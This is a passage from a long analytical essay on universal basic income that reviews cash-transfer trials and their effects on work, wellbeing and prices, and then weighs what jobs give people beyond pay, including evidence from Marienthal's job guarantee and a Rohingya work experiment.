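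Another reply is that pensioners don't work, and governments keep paying them. A commenter on *The UBI dystopia*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that American Social Security is nearly universal, rarely rechecks who qualifies, and has too many voters behind it for politicians to cut. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and the public thinks pensioners have earned their payments. A generation that had never worked could not claim to have earned a basic income. Nearly every voter would receive it, but that would protect people only while elections decide who governs.

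The essay itself describes a slower danger, in which a government might pay everyone at first and then exclude unpopular groups one at a time, such as prisoners, migrants or people who joined the wrong protest. Those who remained would know that they could be excluded too. Its main example is Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which checked benefit claims against people's income averaged over a whole year. A student who earned 13,000 dollars in six months, and correctly claimed benefits for the next six, would appear to have earned 500 a fortnight all year and to have cheated. Many people received demands for money they did not owe, and the government eventually paid about 1.2 billion US dollars to settle a lawsuit.

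Commenters replied that these abuses come from conditions, so they are a reason to make the payment unconditional. The essay answers that a real scheme would probably grow out of existing welfare offices and keep their practices. Anthropic's framework would indeed reach a common floor by extending unemployment insurance, whose claimants must already show officials that they qualify.

A government could also let the payment shrink relative to the economy without excluding anyone. If it fixed the grant at 12,000 dollars while the economy grew by 15 percent a year, the cost would fall from 10 percent of GDP to 2.5 percent within ten years. Growiec and colleagues expect the owners of capital to lobby for this kind of slow growth in the payment. Owning shares would protect citizens from this only as long as the courts were willing to enforce their claims against the companies.

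## What people did when they were given unconditional money

The cost of a basic income depends on how much people would keep working. Since 1968, researchers have measured how people respond by paying some of them and comparing them with similar people who get little or nothing.

### Who received the money

The oldest trials tested a negative income tax, in which the grant shrinks as a family earns more. The American government ran them in New Jersey (with one site in Pennsylvania), Gary, Seattle and Denver, and Canada ran one in Winnipeg. Low-income families received the grant, mostly for three years, while a control group did not. In *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments*, Riddell and Riddell (2025) reanalysed the results for two-parent families. Canada had closed its trial without paying for any analysis, so they digitised the missing paper records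 from an archive in Winnipeg, which raised the sample by 65 percent to 821 couples.

The most detailed modern evidence comes from the American trial that Altman helped to fund. OpenResearch, a non-profit, studied 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, whose household income averaged about $29,900. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 of them, chosen at random, received $1,000 a month, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month. The larger grant raised a typical household's income by about 40 percent. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) followed both groups through surveys, payroll records and time diaries on a phone app. The last main survey had a 96 percent response rate.

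A German trial gave 122 people 1,200 euros a month from June 2021 to May 2024. According to the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management, which took part in the research, the recipients were working people aged 21 to 40 who took home between 1,100 and 2,600 euros a month. The grant therefore added at least 46 percent to their incomes. DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project* reports that around 140,000 private donors paid for the study.

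Finland paid 560 euros a month to 2,000 unemployed people in 2017 and 2018 and let them keep the money if they found work. Stockton, California, paid 500 dollars a month to 125 residents for two years from February 2019. Alaska's yearly oil dividend, by contrast, goes to every resident and has no end date. It was worth 1,606 dollars in 2019.

In rural Kenya, the American charity GiveDirectly gives money to whole villages. About 5,000 people received monthly payments in the period Michigan Public (2023) described. Some villages get 22.50 dollars a month per person, about two thirds of the extreme poverty line there, promised for 12 years. Others got the same monthly amount for only two years, or a single payment of 500 dollars. After two years, when recipients in each group had received roughly the same total, *Universal Basic Income: Short-Term Results from a Long-Term Experiment in Kenya*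 (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) compared all three groups with similar villages that had received nothing.

### Did people work less?

OpenResearch's recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than the control group, a drop of around 5 percent. They were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job, which accounts for most of the drop in hours. If 4 in every 100 recipients gave up a 32-hour job, the average would fall by 1.3 hours even if nobody else changed their hours. Many low-paid jobs offer little choice of hours, and before the payments began, 44 percent of the participants with jobs wanted to work more or less than they did.

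Recipients' partners, who did not receive the grant themselves, cut their hours by about as much as recipients did. Recipients' households got $11,400 a year more than households in the control group, but their other income fell by about $3,200, or 28 cents for each extra dollar, leaving them about $8,200 better off.

The negative income tax caused larger reductions in work, especially among women. Women in two-parent families worked 26 percent fewer hours in Winnipeg, 21 percent fewer in Denver and 36 percent fewer in New Jersey. The New Jersey percentage is large partly because few of these women already had jobs. Their hours fell by 86 a year, compared with 144 in Winnipeg. Men worked 10 percent fewer hours in Denver and 8 percent fewer in Winnipeg, and their hours did not clearly change in New Jersey.

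Economists had long described the effects of these trials as small, except in Seattle and Denver. Riddell and Riddell disagree, mainly because they use more complete data. The original New Jersey analysts left out about half the families, including couples who had separated or missed too many interviews, and ignored the first and last six months. The new analysis also sets aside Gary and Seattle, where the families on the scheme differed from the control group before the payments began. In Seattle, the whole control group joined in December 1970, but half of the families on the scheme joined between August and October 1971, after mass layoffs at Boeing had pushed local unemployment to 14 percent. Dolan (2026) reports in *Newly unearthed records rewrite the history of North America's basic income experiments* that the *Journal of Public Economics* has since published the reanalysis.

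A negative income tax can discourage work in two ways. Recipients can afford to work less (the income effect), and they keep less of each dollar they earn because the grant shrinks as their earnings rise (the substitution effect). A basic income on its own has only the income effect, but the taxes that pay for it would add a substitution effect.

Unconditional money can also lead people to work more if they were already on a scheme that discouraged work. Riddell and Riddell (2024), in *Welfare versus Work under a Negative Income Tax*, found that single mothers who had been on welfare in Denver and Manitoba worked more under the negative income tax, probably because it let them keep more of their pay than welfare did.

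Several other trials found little or no change in work:

- **Germany:** Bernard, Bohmann and colleagues found no change in employment. A small shift towards part-time work could have been chance. If it was real, it cost the government about 7.5 percent of the grant in lost revenue, or 90 euros a month per recipient.
- **Finland:** Recipients' employment did not clearly change in the first year. In the second they worked about six days more than other unemployed people, but the government had meanwhile tightened its rules for benefit claimants, so the cause is uncertain.
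- **Baby's First Years:** In this American trial, 400 low-income mothers received 333 dollars a month for about six years and 600 others received 20. The larger payment had no effect on whether mothers worked.
- **Kenya:** People worked as much as before but moved from wage jobs into self-employment.

One study found that Alaska's dividend had no effect on work, while another estimated that for every 10 percent of extra income, men worked about 1.5 percent less and married women 1.8 percent less.

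The many small American pilots are less informative. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), both at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, collected 122 pilots from 2017 to 2025 in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*. Only 30 assigned the money at random and published employment results. On average, the grants in those 30 raised the share of recipients in work by 0.8 percentage points, but this average gives a pilot with 100 recipients the same weight as one with 3,202. In the four pilots with at least 500 recipients, employment fell by 3.2 points on average, while in the other 26 it rose by about 1.4.

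A rise of that size in a small pilot could easily be luck. The median pilot had 151 recipients and 175 people in its control group, and about half of participants had jobs. With groups that small, chance alone could produce an employment gap of up to 11 points in either direction, and a larger one in one trial in twenty. Stockton's result made headlines because the share of recipients in full-time work rose from 28 to 40 percent in a year. The control group's share rose from 32 to 37 percent, so the extra gain was 7 points, or about nine people.

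Unconditional cash seems to increase work in low- and middle-income countries. A review that combined 115 studies of 72 programs there found that recipients worked more on average, earned more, ate better and kept more children in school. Knight (2026) reprints the review's abstract in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analysis*.

The table compares the main trials.

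| Trial | Recipients | Payment | Length | Comparison | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative income tax (Denver, New Jersey, Winnipeg) | Low-income couples | Grant that shrank as earnings rose | Mostly 3 years | Couples without the grant | Women's hours down 21 to 36%; men's down 8 to 10%, or no clear change |
| OpenResearch | 1,000 people on low incomes | $1,000 a month | 3 years | 2,000 people on $50 | 1.3 fewer hours a week; employment down 4.1 points |
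| Germany | 122 workers living alone | €1,200 a month | 3 years | About 1,580 others | No clear change |
| Finland | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month | 2 years | Other unemployed people | No clear change in year 1; 6 more days in year 2 |
| Stockton | 125 residents | $500 a month | 2 years | Control group | Full-time work up 12 points, against 5 |
| Baby's First Years | 400 low-income mothers | $333 a month | About 6 years | 600 mothers on $20 | None found |
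| Alaska | Every resident | $1,606 in 2019 | Permanent | Statistical estimates | None, or a small fall |
| Kenya | About 5,000 villagers | $22.50 a month | 2 or 12 years | Similar villages | No overall change; fewer wage jobs |
| 30 randomised US pilots | Mostly people on low incomes | About $600 a month on average | 19 months on average | Control groups | Employment up 0.8 points; down 3.2 in the four largest |

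### Why the results differ

Small samples explain much of the variation, but there are other reasons.

The German and American trials recruited different households. The German researchers explain in UBIE's *Debunking the social hammock myth* that they excluded people who lived with others in order to isolate the grant's effect on the individual. In the American OpenResearch trial, recipients' partners accounted for almost half of the fall in couples' working hours, and in the 1970s trials women in couples responded most. A German trial that included couples might have found a larger effect. The actual trial had only 107 recipients in its analysis, so it could also easily have missed a fall of an hour a week.

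Recipients' starting incomes also mattered in the OpenResearch trial, where people who began above the poverty line cut their earnings more than people below it. People who already get by can use the money to leave a bad job, while people with almost nothing may use it to buy tools or pay a bus fare so they can work more.

The pilots' grants ranged from 18 to 87 percent of household income, but Corinth and Mayhew did not find that larger grants reduced work more. One would expect that pattern, and the small pilots' results vary so much by chance that they could hide a real one.

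The effect can also take time to appear. In OpenResearch's study, the gap in employment and hours between recipients and the control group widened over the first two years or so, then seemed to narrow as the payments neared their end and more recipients looked for work. A one-year pilot would not have shown most of this change.

Most pilots relied on surveys alone, which can also give wrong results when people stop answering. Suppose a grant has no effect, and 50 of 100 recipients and 50 of 100 people in the control group have jobs. If 30 jobless people in the control group stop replying because they get nothing from the study, 50 of the remaining 70, or 71 percent, will have jobs, and the grant will seem to have reduced employment by 21 points. If jobless recipients drop out instead, the grant will seem to have increased employment. In pilots that reported the figure, 37 percent of participants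 dropped out on average, and 55 percent did in Los Angeles. People who do reply may misreport their work. OpenResearch's surveys showed employment falling by 2.3 points, while payroll records, which miss most gig work, showed a fall of 6.6 points.

### What they did with the time

Recipients in the OpenResearch study mostly spent the extra time on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in the time recipients spent on childcare, exercise, looking for work or improving their skills. Recipients thought more about starting a business but were not clearly more likely to start one. Their average spell without a job lasted 8.6 months instead of 7.8, but the jobs they found were no better, and their hourly pay did not rise.

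These results count against Zajack's prediction that a secure income would lead people towards personal growth and helping others. The recipients did not spend noticeably more time with friends or family. But Zajack was writing about a permanent income, and three years may be too short for people to reorganise their lives around new goals.

In Germany, slightly more recipients than non-recipients enrolled in training or education. In Winnipeg, women on the negative income tax went to church about 20 percent more often, and 27 percent more of them were satisfied with their husband's help at home. In Kenya, people started businesses. *UBI Piloters Network* (2026) summarises a small pilot in three Indigenous communities in the Peruvian Amazon, which paid people for two years and trained them in managing money. Recipients spent less time on insecure wage work outside their communities and more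 time on their own farms and with their families.

Leisure has some value, even if it doesn't show up in economic statistics. In *How a Sam Altman-backed study into guaranteed income was widely misinterpreted* (2024), Jesús Gerena, who runs UpTogether, a charity that manages guaranteed income programs, objected when reporters concluded that cash had made people "less productive". He has a stake in these programs, but Vivalt and colleagues also think the main benefit is that recipients have more choice about how to use their time and money. More than half of recipients' extra spending went on essentials such as food, housing and transport, according to Mureithi's *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (2026).

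### Health and wellbeing

In the first year, OpenResearch's recipients were more satisfied with their lives than the control group, reported less stress and had more secure access to food. By the second year these gains were too small to distinguish from chance, and by the end they were gone. Vivalt and colleagues compare this to the "hedonic treadmill", the tendency of people to get used to better circumstances. Half of the 30 randomised American pilots lasted 15 months or less, so their results may include gains that would have faded later.

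Physical health did not clearly improve either. Recipients were more likely to report a disability, by about 4 percentage points on a base of 31 percent. Vivalt and colleagues suggest that people with more money may have seen doctors more often and received more diagnoses. The difference was no longer statistically significant by the end of the trial.

The German recipients' wellbeing improved and stayed higher for all three years, according to WU Vienna's *Long-term study finds stable labor supply and lasting gains in well-being* (2026). Saving may explain the contrast with the American trial. The Germans saved over a third of the money, so they became more secure every month, while the Americans spent nearly all of theirs and finished with about the same net worth as the control group. It may also matter that the Germans all had jobs and incomes they could live on before the grant started.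 The German result is less certain than the American one because the trial had only 107 recipients.

In Winnipeg, recipients were about 5 percentage points more likely to say they were happy, and wives were still more satisfied with their marriages about two years into the trial. This contradicts one of the best-known claims about guaranteed incomes. Researchers reported in the 1970s that payments in Seattle and Denver broke up marriages, which reduced support for the policy in Congress. Riddell and Riddell found that the effect came entirely from Seattle, where recipients and the comparison group had differed from the start. Payments in Denver and Winnipeg did not increase divorce, and neither did OpenResearch's.

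Recent local pilots have mostly measured financial security. One in Atlanta paid 300 low-income residents $500 a month. Recipients were more than twice as likely as the comparison group to be able to afford an unexpected $400 bill, and their employment rate did not change (Mureithi, 2026, *Can political leadership help move guaranteed income from temporary pilots*). In Brookline, Massachusetts, 53 public housing residents received $750 a month for a year until late 2026. Everyone who was behind on rent at the start caught up, but the residents also had years of coaching, so the money may not be the only cause (Mureithi, 2026, *Dozens of Brookline public housing residents got $750 a month*). Homeless people in San Francisco and Los Angeles who received $750 a month were less likely than others to still be living on the streets, according to interim results in Axios' *Basic income pilot shows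 reduction in homelessness* (2023).

The San Francisco Bay Area has hosted several pilots, including one that paid ten single mothers 2,000 dollars a month for a year. Others, with funding from Google, paid roughly 1,300 dollars a month for a year, and a *New York Times* reporter followed some of the recipients. In an interview for Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026), he described a young mother in Santa Cruz who attended community college while supporting her mother and sister, who had moved in after a death in the family. Other recipients took their children to an amusement park for the first time. These accounts show what the money was worth to particular people, but not its average effect, which two randomised trials in the area should measure. Business Insider's *Google is co-funding a guaranteed basic income trial* (2024) describes one with 225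 families on 1,000 dollars a month and 225 on 50 dollars. UCSF is running the other with 300 homeless families in Santa Clara County.

Few trials have looked at what happens after the payments stop, and the UBI piloters network called the question largely unanswered in September 2026. OpenResearch's payroll records suggest that the employment gap between recipients and the control group narrows once payments end. Recipients were still less likely to have jobs, but the remaining difference could have been due to chance.

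### Prices and local jobs

Most pilots are too small to affect local prices or wages, but the Kenyan trial paid entire villages. Those villages gained businesses and revenue, mostly outside farming. Prices in nearby markets did not clearly change, according to a passage of the paper that a commenter quotes under *Early findings from the world's largest UBI study*. However, the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful rise.

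GiveDirectly's single payment of 500 dollars did at least as much for the local economy as its 12-year income, while the two-year income did noticeably less. Banerjee and colleagues think this is because many investments need a large sum at once, and poor people find it hard to save or borrow. Someone can open a small shop with 500 dollars but not with 22.50 a month. A long-term promise also makes it safer to invest, because the next payment will come even if the shop fails.

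The result may not carry over to richer countries. In a village where people have spare time and there are few shops, new spending can lead people to produce more, but in a city with too few homes, it might mainly raise rents. Alaska's dividend may be a better guide because it reaches a whole American state, though it is only about an eighth of Yang's 12,000 dollars a year. Spending the dividend may create local jobs, which could offset any fall in people's willingness to work and help explain why one study found no overall effect.

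### When fewer hours are a cost

The harm from a fall in working hours depends on how easily employers can find someone else to do the work. Suppose a cleaner who earns 20 dollars an hour uses her grant to work an hour less each week. If employers are short of cleaners, nobody does that hour of work, and the country loses 20 dollars' worth of cleaning. The cleaner chose to swap her wage for free time, so she is no worse off. But at a tax rate of 25 percent, the government loses 5 dollars in tax that other taxpayers must replace.

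If other people are queuing for her job, one of them works the hour she gives up. The cleaning still gets done, the government still collects the tax, and someone who wanted more work gets it. In the village with four jobs for five people, a worker who leaves to live on the grant frees a job for the fifth villager. If a machine can do the hour's work at about the same cost, the cleaning also gets done, but the government must tax the earnings from the machine to recover the lost revenue.

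The OpenResearch trial took place while low-paid workers' wages were rising quickly, so the hours its recipients stopped working were probably a real loss. The same fall in hours would matter much less in the economy Korinek and Juelfs describe, where many jobs pay too little to live on. Most countries could be between these two conditions for a long time, with too many applicants for office jobs and too few for care work. A grant might then worsen the shortage of carers even while it reduced the number of people competing for office jobs.

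### What no pilot has tested

Nobody has tested payments that last for life, go to everyone, come from taxes and are made in an economy short of jobs. Each of these conditions could change the results.

Someone who knows that a grant will end in three years has good reason to keep a job, so pilots may understate how much a permanent income would reduce work. But a temporary grant may also encourage people to take time off while it lasts. Lottery winners offer some evidence about the effects of a lasting income, since a large prize can support a person for decades. Corinth and Mayhew cite a study in which American winners cut their earnings by 52 cents for every extra dollar of unearned income, nearly twice the reduction among OpenResearch's households. Lottery players, though, tend to have higher incomes and take more risks than low-income people in general.

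If everyone receives a grant, working less may become more acceptable, and employers may have to raise pay for unpleasant jobs. Canada's trial included a whole town, Dauphin, where every low-income family could claim payments, but nobody has digitised the surveys from there.

Donors, charities and pandemic relief funds paid for most recent pilots, so the pilots included neither the taxes that would discourage recipients from working nor the people who would pay more in tax than they received. Under a 17 percent wage tax, a person would break even at about 72,000 dollars a year, while the average household in the randomised pilots had an income of about 19,000. It is still unknown how much high earners would cut back on work and how much revenue the government would lose as a result.

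**In an economy short of jobs.** Altman supported the OpenResearch study because he thought AI might make a basic income necessary, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. But most recent pilots began after American unemployment had fallen close to its pre-pandemic level. Seattle in 1971 was closer to the situation he had in mind, but the mass layoffs are probably part of why the results of the trial there are unreliable.

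### The disagreement that trials cannot settle

Even a perfect trial would not settle the whole dispute. In *The Fatal Trap UBI Boosters Keep Falling Into*, Widerquist argues that claims such as "no one will work" and "we can't afford it" usually express a moral belief that people who refuse a job should get nothing. Any grant large enough to live on allows people to refuse a job, so those who hold this belief will object to it whatever a pilot finds. They can treat even a small fall in hours worked as proof of failure.

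He therefore thinks supporters such as Stockton's mayor are wrong to celebrate trials in which people worked more. He argues that small grants to people who work little tend to increase work, while larger grants to people in full-time jobs often reduce it, so supporters who treat the first result as a success will have to treat the second as a failure. He would rather they emphasised lower stress, better food and paid-off debts, and defended people who use the money to leave the worst jobs.

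He is right that data on hours worked can't settle whether an able-bodied person owes work in return for an income. A voter who shares White's view of reciprocity and one who shares Van Parijs's could accept every figure in the table and still disagree. But if supporters follow his advice and base their case on happiness, OpenResearch's results are a problem for them, because the gains in happiness had faded by the second year.

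He also overstates the evidence when he writes that no participant in these experiments responds by dropping out of the labour force. OpenResearch's recipients were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job, although few if any of them may have left work for good. He concludes that the evidence "decisively contradicts" the claim that a basic income is unaffordable. The evidence shows that most people on low incomes keep working when they receive temporary grants, but affordability also depends on how the people who would pay the taxes respond, which the pilots did not study.

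## What people lose besides pay, and whether organised work can replace it

The cash pilots measured what people do with extra money while jobs are still available. If AI removes the jobs, a grant may replace the wage, but a job also provides things that can't be given as cash.

The standard account of what people lose besides pay comes from the Austrian social psychologist Marie Jahoda. In 1933 she and two colleagues published a study of Marienthal, a village in Lower Austria where most people had worked at one factory until it closed in the Depression. She later argued that pay is the only intended benefit of a job, but that a job also has five unintended ones. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) lists them as time structure, social contact, status and identity, regular activity, and collective purpose. A bookkeeper at a building firm gets all five. She has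 to be at her desk by eight, sees people outside her family, has an answer when strangers ask what she does, keeps busy, and helps to put up houses she could not build alone. If she lost her job, a UBI equal to her salary would replace her pay but would not by itself provide these other benefits.

Jahoda blamed the distress of unemployed people mainly on the loss of these five benefits. The psychologist David Fryer blamed the loss of income, because people who are short of money cannot make plans or act on them. If he is right, a UBI would remove most of the harm. Researchers in Australia tested both accounts on a group of unemployed people and found that financial strain predicted their wellbeing best. Status, time structure and collective purpose also predicted it, while social contact and regular activity did not. The researchers measured people only once, so they could not tell whether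 the losses caused the distress or whether distressed people felt their losses more keenly.

Chan and colleagues also cite a study of plant closures in Denmark, which has generous benefits. Losing a job raised a worker's risk of dying by 79 percent in that year, and the risk was still 11 percent higher 20 years later. The harm may not show up in day-to-day mood. Some research finds that unemployed people feel about as cheerful as employed people from hour to hour, since they have swapped work for leisure, yet rate their lives as a whole much lower.

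### The price of quitting

One way to find out what a job is worth besides its pay is to ask people how much money it would take for them to leave it. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, asked workers this in a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, which Google DeepMind supported. Each worker was first offered a guaranteed income of 60 percent of their current salary, with benefits such as pensions preserved, if they left their job. The offer rose by 10 percentage points each time they refused, up to 120 percent.

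Jacobs also sorted 6,224 of the workers by what they rated as most important in their working lives. The table gives the lowest offer that at least half of each group accepted. The last two columns come from a separate question about how people would spend their time if they lost their job and received a basic income. Respondents could choose several activities.

| What the worker values most | Share of workers | Half would quit at | Would refuse even 120% | Would look for paid work or start a business | Would volunteer or care for others |
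|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The work itself (purpose, learning, contributing to society) | 33% | 90% of salary | 23% | 46% | 57% |
| Company and belonging | 23% | 80% | 17% | 46% | 51% |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 80% | 14% | 39% | 46% |
| Status and recognition | 17% | 70% | 17% | 55% | 45% |

Four in five respondents were satisfied with their jobs, but about three quarters of workers said they would quit for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, and slightly more than half would do so for 80 percent of it. A fifth would stay even if offered 120 percent. This share is about the same among people on low and high incomes. It is 29 percent in India, where the online sample was mostly graduates, and 16 to 18 percent in the other three countries.

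Jacobs sets out the reasoning behind the question in a formula:

T* = M + (N_W − N_NW) / α

The smallest income for which a person would quit their job is T* = M + (N_W − N_NW)/α. M is their salary, N_W is the value of everything the job gives them besides pay, and N_NW is the value of what they would have instead if they stopped working. Dividing by α, the value of an extra unit of money, converts the difference into a sum of money. Suppose a teacher earns 2,000 a month, and what she gets from teaching besides pay is worth 300 a month more to her than what she would do at home. She would quit for 2,300, or 115 percent of her salary. A colleague with the same salary who would pay 400 a month to stop teaching would quit for 1,600, or 80 percent.

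By this formula, most workers resemble the colleague, because anyone who would leave for less than their full salary values what they would do without the job more than everything the job gives them besides pay. Jacobs concludes that a basic income may be necessary but could fail to compensate people for what they lose. The survey answers support that conclusion for the quarter of workers who would refuse an income equal to their salary. Many of the others would be better off if the grant matched their pay. But Yang's 12,000 dollars a year is a fifth of the 60,000 that Jacobs gives as the median full-time American salary, and the lowest offer in the survey was three times as generous.

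The survey probably overstates how many people would quit under a UBI, because its offer was payment for leaving, whereas people would receive a UBI even if they stayed. Lottery winners are a closer match because they keep the prize whether or not they work. In American and Swedish studies that Chan and colleagues reviewed, between 85 and 89 percent of winners kept working, although average prizes ranged from just under 400,000 dollars to 7.2 million. Many took a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time or shortened their hours. Estimates of how much less winners work differ widely. In one study in the review, winners spent about 11 percent of their unearned income on extra free time, a much smaller response than in the study that Corinth and Mayhew cite.

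### Do people who work for the money lose the most?

Jacobs's results suggest that people who need outside reasons to work don't lose the most when paid work shrinks, at least when the grant is generous. The argument for protecting them assumes that they do. Workers who care most about pay were the least likely to refuse every offer, and 79 percent of them would spend at least some of their time on rest, hobbies or travel. Workers who care most about the work itself wanted the most money to leave it. If being penalised means having a worse life, and not just less money, it isn't obvious that a UBI penalises extrinsic motivation.

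Jacobs goes too far in describing the pay group as functionally retiring. Since 39 percent of them also chose paid work or a business, at most 61 percent planned to do neither, and many of those would volunteer or look after someone. The group's contentment also depends on the size of the grant. Someone who drops from 60,000 dollars a year to 12,000 loses four fifths of their income, and people who work for the money would presumably mind that most.

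People motivated by status, another extrinsic motive, would quit for less money than anyone else, but more than half of them would look for other paid work or start a business. Jacobs suggests that they see a guaranteed income as a cushion while they try for something more prestigious. That plan depends on better jobs being available. If AI took those jobs too, the people who look cheapest to buy out might be among the hardest to satisfy.

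The groups also differ from the psychologists' categories, since Jacobs counts people who want to contribute to society as intrinsically motivated, while Ryan and Deci would call that an extrinsic motive that the person endorses. About a third of the workers rated two or three rewards equally highly, and the tie-breaking rule often moved people who valued both pay and purpose out of the pay group. More than 26 percent of workers therefore care a great deal about pay.

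More seriously, the survey did not measure whether people can fill their days without a wage to work for, which is Owen's difficulty once the machines arrive. Nobody asked Jacobs's respondents whether they could start anything without a push. The formula also leaves out habit and the daily timetable, which Jacobs treats as part of the unexplained remainder. Jacobs warns that the answers are hypothetical and that no respondent left a job as a result. Someone can sincerely tick "hobbies" on a survey and then spend a year doing very little.

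Enthusiasts also differ in how much they lose, depending mostly on whether the activity they love needs an organisation. Ines can paint without an employer, but a nurse who loves working in an operating theatre cannot do that at home.

### The same money with and without a job

Evidence from behaviour comes from the camps in southern Bangladesh where several hundred thousand Rohingya refugees have lived since fleeing Myanmar in 2017. Formal work is illegal for them, and only 11 percent of the people who took part had worked in the month before. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, report an experiment there with 745 refugees, whom they divided at random into three groups for eight weeks:

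- **Work:** 150 taka a day for about three days a week, or 450 taka (5.30 dollars) a week.
- **Cash:** 450 taka a week for answering a five-minute survey.
- **Control:** 50 taka a week for answering the same survey.

The workers walked around their block four times a day and marked on picture sheets what fifteen of their neighbours were doing. This took about two and a half hours a day. The researchers told the workers that charities would use the results to plan services.

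The job raised an index of psychological wellbeing by 0.21 units compared with the control group. The cash alone raised it by 0.06, a difference that could have been chance. The workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests and reported fewer days of illness. Their depression eased more than that of Rohingya mothers who received a year of weekly counselling in a separate trial. At the end, the researchers offered the workers one more week of work, and 66 percent were willing to give up a cash payment to work it unpaid. The payment was as much as 200 taka, more than a day's wage.

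Hussam and colleagues then looked for the part of the job that had helped, with mixed results for Jahoda's list. Giving some workers a calendar of their shifts in advance, while others learned their schedule week by week, made no difference. This was a weak test of time structure, since both groups had a job to get up for. The workers did not spend noticeably less time idle than the cash group, and they did not have more conversations on working days. The best-supported explanation was that they felt more valuable to their families. This was mainly true of men, whose sense of their rank in the family rose when they had a job and fell when they received only cash. Women's sense of their rank rose whether they received a job or only cash.

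The study by Hussam and colleagues is the cleanest available test of whether a job does something that equal pay does not, but its setting was unusual. The job was easy, sociable and part-time, and the refugees had few other ways to fill their days or earn respect. The men in the cash group may also have felt singled out for a handout, and a payment to every adult might not have that effect. Hussam and colleagues warn against assuming that the effect would be the same size elsewhere.

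### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

Ninety years after Jahoda's study of unemployment in Marienthal, the public employment service of Lower Austria tested a job guarantee there. From October 2020 to March 2024, it guaranteed a job to everyone in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal, who had been out of work for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner (2025) evaluated the scheme, which they had helped to design, in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*.

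Participants trained for about eight weeks and could then take a job with a private employer. The service paid all of their labour costs for the first three months and 66 percent for the next nine. Those who didn't find such a job joined a new social enterprise, where they restored furniture, looked after public gardens, helped elderly residents and refurbished the local museum. Some of these projects were their own ideas. Staff fitted the hours and tasks to each person's health and family duties, and nobody lost benefits for turning a job down. Of the 112 people who became eligible over the three and a half years, 80 found work, 45 of them at the social enterprise.

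Kasy and Lehner sorted the first 62 participants into pairs with similar histories and chose at random which member of each pair would start four months earlier. They compared the two groups when the early group was working and the other had barely begun training. The early group's income was 1,280 euros a month, against 888 for the other group. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures Jahoda's five benefits together with financial strain, the early group scored 0.68 and the other 0.57. The clearest improvements were in financial strain and in feeling recognised by other people. Time structure, contact and collective purpose also improved, but with barely twenty people in each group, those differences could have been due to chance. Anxiety and depression did not clearly change.

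The job also raised incomes by 44 percent, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the work from the effect of the pay. The results over time are a hint that the work itself helped. OpenResearch's cash grant raised household incomes by a similar proportion, and the gains in wellbeing had faded by the second year, whereas the Austrian participants were still doing better than unemployed people in similar towns after a year of work. But fewer than a third of the people Kasy and Lehner approached in the other towns answered that second survey, and the long-term unemployed may have had more to gain than the Americans, many of whom had jobs. Hussam and colleagues gave one group a job and another group the same money, and a trial like theirs in a rich country would be much more informative.

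The scheme avoided some problems that economists expect from job guarantees. Short-term unemployment did not rise relative to similar towns, so the new jobs do not seem to have displaced other workers. People who had recently lost a job found another faster than in the comparison towns, which is evidence against the fear that they would wait for the guarantee. The authorities spent 1,092 euros a month on each person, compared with 850 elsewhere, and Kasy and Lehner estimate that about 30 percent of the cost came back in taxes and social insurance contributions.

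### Why many retired people manage

Retired people have usually lost the same five benefits as the unemployed, yet most retirees are fine. In one study in the review by Chan and colleagues, retirement had little effect on the wellbeing of about 70 percent of retirees, and another 25 percent dipped and then recovered. But among the 20 to 30 percent of retirees who feel that somebody or something forced them out of work, wellbeing falls much as it does in unemployment. A study of mothers found a similar pattern. Those who stayed at home but wanted a job were the worst adjusted, worse than those who had to work but wanted to be at home.

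Status seems to matter as much as choice. In Germany, unemployed people who reached retirement age became markedly more satisfied with their lives, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. Across Europe, depression among unemployed people fell by 23 percent when they passed the age of early retirement. They had no more to do than before, but people no longer expected them to have a job. In Britain, unemployment hurts less when a person's partner, household or region is out of work too.

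These findings fit the evidence from the camp and from Marienthal where, apart from money, recognition also showed the clearest gains. They suggest that the psychological harm of losing work depends on how many others lose it. A few million displaced people among a majority with jobs would fully feel the expectation to work, and a UBI would not remove it. The expectation might fade if most people stopped working. Pensioners are an imperfect guide, though, because people think pensioners have earned their retirement.

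Chan and colleagues conclude that purely material remedies such as UBI "fall significantly short". However, they left trials of basic income out of their review because most participants in those trials still work, and the Australian study they rely on found that money mattered most. Their agreement with Jacobs is also weaker support than it looks, since they all work at Google DeepMind and thank each other for comments in their papers. A milder conclusion is still reasonable, namely that a UBI would remove the largest single source of distress but leave others.

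### Paying people to do something

If people need more than money, a government could give them outside reasons to be active, most directly through a job guarantee, a public offer of paid work to anyone who wants it. The Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young American men on conservation work during the Depression, is a good precedent. According to research in the review, taking part lengthened the men's lives by about a year and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6 percent.

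The Gulf states show what can go wrong when public jobs become the normal way to share a country's wealth. In 2001 most of them employed more than 60 percent of their working citizens in the public sector. The jobs paid well and required little work, and the people who held them were happier than people in private firms. Many young people preferred to stay unemployed until a public job opened up. When oil prices fell in the 2010s, governments struggled to move citizens into other work, and some repressed protests over subsidy cuts. A country that shared its AI income through public jobs would run the same risk if that income dropped.

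Subsidised private jobs, such as those in the Austrian scheme, cost less to organise because the employer provides the work. They help as long as employers still want to hire people. Once a machine can do the job for almost nothing, the subsidy would have to cover nearly the whole wage permanently.

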